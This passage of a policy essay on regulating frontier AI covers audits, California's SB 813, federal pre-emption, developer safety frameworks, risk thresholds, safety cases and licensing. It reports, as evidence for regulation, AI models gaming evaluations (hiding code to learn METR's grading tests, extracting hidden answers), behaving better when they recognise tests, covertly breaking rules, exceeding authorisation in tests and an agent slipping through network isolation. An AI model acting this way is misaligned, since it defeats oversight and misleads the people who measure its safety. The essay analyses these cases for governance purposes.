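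If a developer passes the audit, someone outside the company has checked whether it kept its promises, which is useful. At Boeing, an outsider with access to the records might have noticed that nobody had updated the safety assessment for MCAS. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with the Act and the company's own plan. If the plan allows the release of a model with a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and the company follows the plan carefully, it can still pass the audit.

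Auditors also have few established standards to work from. Trade groups told Californian legislators that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups had an interest in opposing audits, but they were right that nobody yet has agreed methods for checking a frontier model, as accountants do for a balance sheet. An earlier version of SB 53 required an annual audit, but California dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

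### How California's certification defence disappeared

California considered giving compliance much more legal weight in SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant who proved the product was certified would win the case, except where there was intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

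In April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. An injured person could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, which would not be hard for someone who can afford an expert witness. The bill stalled in committee that May, and McNerney revived it in January 2026.

By June 2026 the bill had changed considerably and would have required a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. Under the stricter set, auditors would have assessed whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose and the severity and likelihood of harm. That would have addressed residual risk directly, although the commission would still have had to decide what "appropriate" meant. McNerney removed the commission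 and both sets of standards on 24 August. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, welcomed the removal in a letter opposing the rest of the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

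The law contains no immunity, defence or presumption of due care, only one sentence on evidence. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a standard identified through the new scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the traditional American position on compliance with safety regulations. The sentence refers to an audit being performed, not passed, so an injured person could presumably use a critical audit against the developer.

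BSA complained that the bill did not explain who would identify these standards, or how a court should decide which one applied. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy voluntary audits in case of a lawsuit, and asked the legislature to state that skipping an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted law provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not create liability on its own. A court may have to decide whether a jury can hear that a developer chose not to have an audit.

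### Whether certified developers deserve a defence

The best argument for the original defence is that a voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join. If certification costs millions and brings no legal benefit, the careless companies, which most need checking, will not apply. Supporters of SB 813, including a group of academics, added that independent experts could revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A defence would also make liability more predictable, which matters to a company whose product millions of people use in ways it did not plan.

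The California Chamber of Commerce opposed Senate Bill 813 because it thought terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" were too vague. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers to be careful about who would certify that a company was making a good-faith effort.

The main objection is that a certified company would have less reason to keep looking for dangers. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that it expects to cause $10 million in harm, and the chance that it will have to pay for that harm is *q*. If money is its only concern, it will fix the flaw when the cost *c* satisfies

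$$c < q \times \$10 \text{ million}$$

If *q* is 60% under ordinary negligence law, the developer will spend up to $6 million. If a rebuttable presumption lowers *q* to 30%, the developer will spend up to $3 million, and if a complete defence lowers *q* to zero, the developer will spend nothing. A $4 million repair that saves the public $10 million would therefore happen only under ordinary negligence law. These figures are invented, and reputation would give most companies some further reason to act.

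The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the defence would have covered companies that use a model as well as the one that made it. A taxi firm could have noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving software, kept the cars on the road and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. A firm would have lost its protection only for intentional misconduct, so firms might have preferred not to look for faults. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the worst penalty a certifier would have faced was losing its designation.

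Lawyers for consumers argued that good certification did not need special legal force, because a company can already tell a court that it followed sound standards. That seems right while nobody knows whether the standards are sound. A defence based on certification would be easier to justify once certifiers had a record of catching dangerous products, but it should probably still lapse when the company learns of a new danger. California's final text lets a court weigh an audit according to its quality.

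### Federal law and pre-emption

The state laws would matter less if Congress replaced them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, and that two of the three speakers at a Washington panel doubted Congress would pass one within a year.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, and in December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade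 Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already displaces some state rules. An executive order or a policy statement cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 stand unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). While an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its plan, a federal verifier could find the plan inadequate even if the company followed it perfectly.

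A compliant developer would then have shown that an outside expert thought its precautions adequate, which is more than any state law requires. The word "acceptable" is the weak point, as it is in the EU's Code of Practice. Fathom, which also supports this bill, welcomes letting competing verifiers refine their own methods under one public standard. But a developer would have reason to hire the most lenient verifier, and the licensing authority would have to compare verifiers' judgments closely to prevent this.

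As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which should help her version.

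Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that followed the accord would have people in place to judge risk, but following it would not show whether they judged risk well.

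### How Anthropic and OpenAI accept the remaining risk

The state laws enforce whatever a developer writes in its framework, so the frameworks contain most of the substantive commitments. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic named capability thresholds, specified the safeguards for each, and pledged to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3, in effect since 24 February 2026, relies more on published argument. Anthropic sets out its safety plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses the danger from its models in regular Risk Reports. Semafor reported that the pledge to pause also no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

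That change shows how little SB 53 sets in advance. The Act was already in force and requires Anthropic to follow its framework, but Anthropic could rewrite the framework and then comply with the new version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework looks more like a checklist. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Remaining risk is acceptable if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

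Outsiders can check a threshold more easily than an argument. A Risk Report can cover dangers that have no written threshold, but readers have to judge its reasoning. OpenAI's framework also depends on judgment, which narrows the difference, because someone at the company has to decide what "sufficiently" means. Neither framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and at both companies the people who accept the risk are also responsible for commercial success.

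Both frameworks also make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI's lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. There is a serious case for such clauses, since the public may gain little if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it. But every developer can make this argument at once, and the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost with a similar defense.

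Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies should not have the final say. His June 2026 essay, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called for mandatory outside testing and a regulator modelled on the FAA that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

### Two decisions in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that the model might pursue aims its developers did not intend, as "low". It had rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier. Unless the company changed what it means by these words, it judged that the risk had risen but was still acceptable.

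A checklist could not have produced that rating, because somebody had to combine test results, what the company knew about the model's behaviour and the strength of its safeguards into one overall view. Publishing the rating also gave the public information that a certificate of compliance would have left out, since both models could have complied with SB 53 equally well. But the ratings are hard to interpret. The risk has risen tenfold if "very low" means a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe and "low" means 1 in 10,000, but it has barely changed if the two models fall just on either side of the boundary between the ratings. Without numbers, or at least a fixed definition of each word, outsiders can't tell how many more such steps Anthropic would accept.

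OpenAI reached the opposite result with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it had not been authorised to do.

None of the state laws appears to have required OpenAI to hold back the model. Under SB 53, OpenAI could apparently have released it with a published report on its risks, as long as the company followed its own framework. The reported problem does not fit neatly into the framework's three capability categories. It concerns what the model tends to do, which the framework considers mainly when OpenAI assesses whether its safeguards are adequate. So OpenAI seems to have held the model back because its staff had seen it misbehave, even though it might have passed as compliant.

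That is the kind of judgment Bazelon wanted from the nuclear regulator, but here it depended on the company. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons for caution, since regulators were watching it closely after the Hugging Face attack. A company without that history, or one about to run out of money, might have gone ahead despite the same test results. OpenAI could also reverse its decision without anyone's permission.

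## Whether frontier AI standards can support a presumption of safety

A future law might go further than those of California, New York and Illinois by presuming that a compliant frontier model is safe enough. That would be reasonable if somebody had weighed the remaining risk, the tests tracked harm, the new model resembled those the standard was written for, outsiders could show special circumstances, and the rule-maker revised the standard in time. As of late 2026, frontier AI standards don't fully meet any of these conditions, although they come close for a few well-understood hazards.

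### Whether anyone has stated the remaining risk

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that AI companies did not appear to have a comparable limit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most companies still use such *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

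A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would misuse the capability or how well others could defend themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats three new models as highly capable in cyberattacks and biology, and describes safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. That is a conclusion about residual risk, but it isn't expressed as a probability that could be compared with a figure such as one in a billion.

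A *risk threshold* would state the limit directly. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.01 successful attacks on the power grid a year, or one a century. Twenty criminal groups try each year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, which rises to 1 in 200 with the model's help. If *n* is the number of attempts, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, the extra attacks each year come to

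$$n(p_1 - p_0) = 20 \times (0.005 - 0.001) = 0.08$$

This is eight times the limit, so the company needs safeguards that remove at least seven-eighths of the added risk. Koessler and colleagues mainly want companies to work backwards from the limit to a capability threshold. In this example, the added risk reaches the limit when *p*₁ is 1.5 in 1,000, so the company should set the threshold at the level of hacking skill that would produce that figure.

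Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of *n*, while the company knows the most about what its model can do. If the true number of attempts is five times the estimate, the extra risk is also five times as high as estimated.

Nuclear engineers handle a similar problem with probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI, but acknowledges that AI systems adapt to new contexts and that people struggle to see how they work. Engineers also have records of how often pumps fail, whereas how often an AI filter fails depends partly on people trying to defeat it, such as criminals who keep rewording a request until it gets through. Researchers have built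 quantitative models of nine kinds of cyber risk, but Ziosi and colleagues still describe the field as nascent.

The NRC's safety goals are a useful precedent because they never became licence conditions. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend that AI risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. Their best argument for thresholds is that a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to rationalise whatever risk its new model carries. They concede that the company could still bias its risk estimate to fit the limit. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, which seems right because the public bears most of the risk.

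Companies often avoid the question of total risk by asking only how much a new model adds to some baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can build up unnoticed this way. If ten models in a row each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, the risk grows by a factor of

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

Each of the ten decisions could look reasonable to the person making it.

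### What the tests measure

In June 2026, METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it counted these attempts:

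| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so if a standard required stronger safeguards above 50 hours, Sol's status would depend on which marking convention was used. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That was sensible, but a presumption is supposed to make this kind of expert judgment unnecessary.

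The test was also running out of difficult tasks, although METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours before METR tested Sol.

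Ability is only part of the danger, because a very capable model may never do anything harmful. Tests of how a model behaves have their own limits. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with misbehaviour in up to 0.3% of tasks, or 3,000 times a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. Aviation engineers combine the known failure rates of individual parts and add backups, so they can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours without flying three billion failure-free hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the internal components of a language model.

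The arithmetic also depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and the researchers found that recognizing a test made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

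Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share *r* of all tests, its rate when it does not recognise a test is

$$m = \frac{r}{1 - a}$$

If a model recognised 90% of its tests and failed none of those, a measured failure rate of 0.4% would mean a true rate of 4%. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently under test, but engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could find the software. A model may learn to behave differently under test during training without anyone intending it.

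METR found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. A better score could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it hides its behaviour better. METR thinks telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

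OpenAI has suggested a partial remedy. The company wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would stop a developer from relying on a test its model had recognised, provided the recognition shows up in something people can read.

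### How long a new model resembles the old ones

In November 2025 METR relied on a presumption of its own. It had already found that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to let them automate AI research or copy themselves and operate beyond human control. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement of this kind because nothing critical to the risk had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world, and because its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fitted the existing trend.

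This is how a presumption should work, because METR checked whether its earlier reasoning still applied. But such reasoning doesn't stay valid for long. Seven months later, METR's lowest estimate for Sol was about four times as high. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a doubling every three and a half months, although their confidence intervals overlap and the real pace could be quite different. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

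$$2^{t/d}$$

If time horizons double every four months, a standard that officials revise every two years would end up covering models with 64 times the time horizon of those they tested when writing it. Those models would not necessarily be 64 times as dangerous, but the officials would have had no experience with anything like them.

New models can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to keep working on a problem for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When some employees began using it, they saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so a standard based on those tests would have passed the model. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use.

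### Who can object

Most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is on the developer's computers, whereas people living near a riverside reactor can at least see the dam upstream. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and can be downloaded by anyone. Outside testers largely depend on an invitation from the developer to evaluate a closed model.

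OpenAI gave METR good access to Sol, letting it test a version without guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR wrote that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR does not accept payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the companies' cooperation to test their next models.

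Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by letting METR test models the companies were using internally and see non-public evidence about the risks. The companies again had a say over that evidence. Even with better access, outside testers would need more staff. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a warning that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests fast enough.

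Employees may be better placed to object than anyone outside the company. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that they can report when a company ignores its own policies. That would help with violations, but an employee who thinks the policy itself is inadequate needs somebody with the power to examine it.

If the law presumed a compliant model safe, most objectors would be in a worse position than opponents of an American reactor, who can at least attend a hearing. Objectors could rebut the presumption in practice only if the developer first disclosed its tests and gave qualified outsiders access, without vetoing what they publish about risk. The developer could still ask them to leave out trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker.

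### Whether the standards keep up

AI companies revise their safety standards far more quickly than the NRC, which took 17 years to revise its generic study of licence renewals. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework within 16 months of updating it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explains that OpenAI did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document, much of which dated from 2023.

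The speed is welcome, but the company is revising its own rules and can loosen them just as quickly. Common standards would make that harder. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's call for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

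Such a body would have expertise that few governments can match, and it could probably change a standard within weeks of an accident. But the companies it covers would also have founded it. A regulator that relied on its standards should be able to reject any of them, and should hear from people the companies did not choose.

### Hazards that a standard could settle

Defenders of standards can make their best case about particular hazards that people understand fairly well, without claiming that a whole model can be certified. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the three dangers the company tracks, for which it says it has mature tests, from "research" categories, for which it was still developing tests. The research categories include *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming in a test) and undermining safeguards. A presumption of safety could cover some of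 the tracked dangers and leave the rest to case-by-case judgment.

Keeping a model off the internet during training is a good candidate for a standard that could support a presumption of safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls this the responsible approach for frontier models. It describes several layers of isolation and says the company has its strongest models try to break out. A standard could specify such barriers, and an inspector could confirm that they exist and hire people to attack them. The test would closely resemble the danger, and the same barriers could serve for many models. Protection against theft of a model has similar advantages.

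Even this hazard isn't fully under control. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, so the standard would need regular revision. But engineers can find and close a gap like this much more easily than they can repair a vague tendency to deceive, and the standard can then require every developer to close it.

A standard can also avoid some measurement problems by assuming the worst. If the law required strong cyber safeguards for every frontier model, nobody would have to establish whether a model's time horizon was 11 hours or 270. The safeguards would still need testing, and existing safeguards have a poor record. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

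An official could therefore reasonably accept that a company's network isolation is adequate because it meets a recent standard that independent attackers have tested. The official would then have more time to examine dangers that no good standard covers. The official should not infer that the model is safe to release, since isolation stops mattering once customers have access.

### When a licence should attach

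Several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models before release, so a licence granted at release would have come too late to prevent them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing a model internally grow as models become more capable. Yet the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies its main risk process to models released outside the company and covers internal ones only in some cases.

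A different problem with licensing a model before training is that nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. At that stage, an official can judge only how the company will contain and monitor the model, and who can stop the training if something goes wrong. The AEC handled a similar difficulty by issuing a construction permit first and an operating licence later.

OpenAI's process has three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A regulator could require separate permission for each stage. Employee use deserves more attention than current law gives it, because employees may connect the model to real tools and data while the public knows nothing about it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use.

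Justice Douglas's warning about momentum also applies here. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent a great deal on it and employees may already depend on it. An official who wants to be able to refuse release should have a real decision to make well before then.

Permission could also depend on a model's capability rather than its stage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed capability level. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said exactly where the level should be or how a developer would pass.

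### A presumption that expires

The smallest departure from a strong presumption would be a weak one with an expiry date. Compliance would count as evidence of safety only for models released within a fixed period after the standard's last review. Any credible sign of a new danger would end it early, and the developer would then have to show that its model was safe enough. If a standard remains sound until the time horizon has grown by a factor *k*, and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the period should last

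$$T = d \log_2 k$$

If the time horizon of new models doubles every four months, a standard that can cope with one doubling lasts four months, and one that can cope with a fourfold increase lasts eight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The time horizon of new models would grow by a factor of about 2.8 between reviews six months apart.

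The formula is only a rough guide, since a new kind of training can suddenly make a standard obsolete. It is useful mainly because it forces the rule-maker to state how much change the standard allows for. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to help the rule-maker finish the review, because inaction would harm them.

### A safety case for each model

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, but it can also reward cheating that the grader misses. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

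Its initial guidelines cover only this part of training. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, test the model's isolation, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. A monitoring system should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. thezvi was unsure whether the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

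*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already made the general argument that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case puts that burden on the people who know the model best, and they can discuss dangers that no standard mentions yet. Regulators can also require a safety case before anyone agrees on the right tests, because the developer has to justify the tests it chose.

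Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. Engineers developed them for mature systems, and they are less valuable when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case also cannot rule out unknown dangers, so a long and confident one may create a false sense of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which aims to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases, describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". That requirement is awkward for a general-purpose model, which customers will use in contexts its developer never considered.

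These are good reasons not to treat a safety case as proof, but most apply even more strongly to a fixed standard. A standard cannot rule out unknown dangers either, and it may not require anyone to look for them. A developer could also write a narrower safety case, such as one for a single training run in an isolated environment, where the context is much clearer.

The more practical worry is that nobody will challenge a safety case's argument. An AI company with a launch date will be tempted to assume that its system is safe, just as the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was. OpenAI's process relies on internal advisers and a board committee to review its decisions. If safety cases are to replace a presumption of safety, somebody outside the company must be able to reject one, as the British offshore regulator can.

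### A separate review of the remaining risk

A regulator could instead accept that a model meets the standard, then ask separately whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as EPA does for toxic air pollutants. The reviewer could look at all of a developer's models together and check whether small increases in risk had added up. The review could also combine different dangers, since a model whose cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks are each tolerable may still be too dangerous overall. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually judge each danger separately and rarely explain how they reach an overall verdict.

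Reviewing each model individually is expensive, but the expense matters less when there are few models. If the law covered only the most capable models from a handful of developers, the regulator could review them one by one, much as the AEC did with its first reactors.

The reviewers would still need some idea of how much risk is too much. A numerical risk threshold would help even if the estimates were poor, because the regulator would have to explain why it approved any model whose estimated risk was above the threshold. Finding reviewers may be harder, since the EU's model-testing unit had only 36 staff in July.

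### Licensing the developer

A licence for the developer would apply before any particular model existed. It could require secure computers, outside testers with guaranteed access, prompt incident reports, and staff with the authority to stop a training run. A company's practices carry over from one model to the next, so checking them once a year might prevent more harm than inspecting each finished product. METR's work inside the four companies was partly a check of this kind, because it examined how their AI agents could cause harm within the companies.

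Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports the concerns of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left. He thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and wanted AI developers to have "layers of redundancy" like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. An official is unlikely to discover from a model's test scores that its developer is working too hastily.

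But a good company can still build a dangerous model, and a licence may encourage officials to trust its holder too much, as the FAA trusted Boeing over MCAS. Established companies would probably help write the licence conditions, and expensive conditions could protect them by keeping new companies out. Requiring a licence only from developers of the most capable models would reduce that problem.

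A sensible regime would require those developers to have both a company licence and a safety case for each major model. The regulator could then stop one dangerous model without closing the company, and could suspend the licence if the same failures kept happening.
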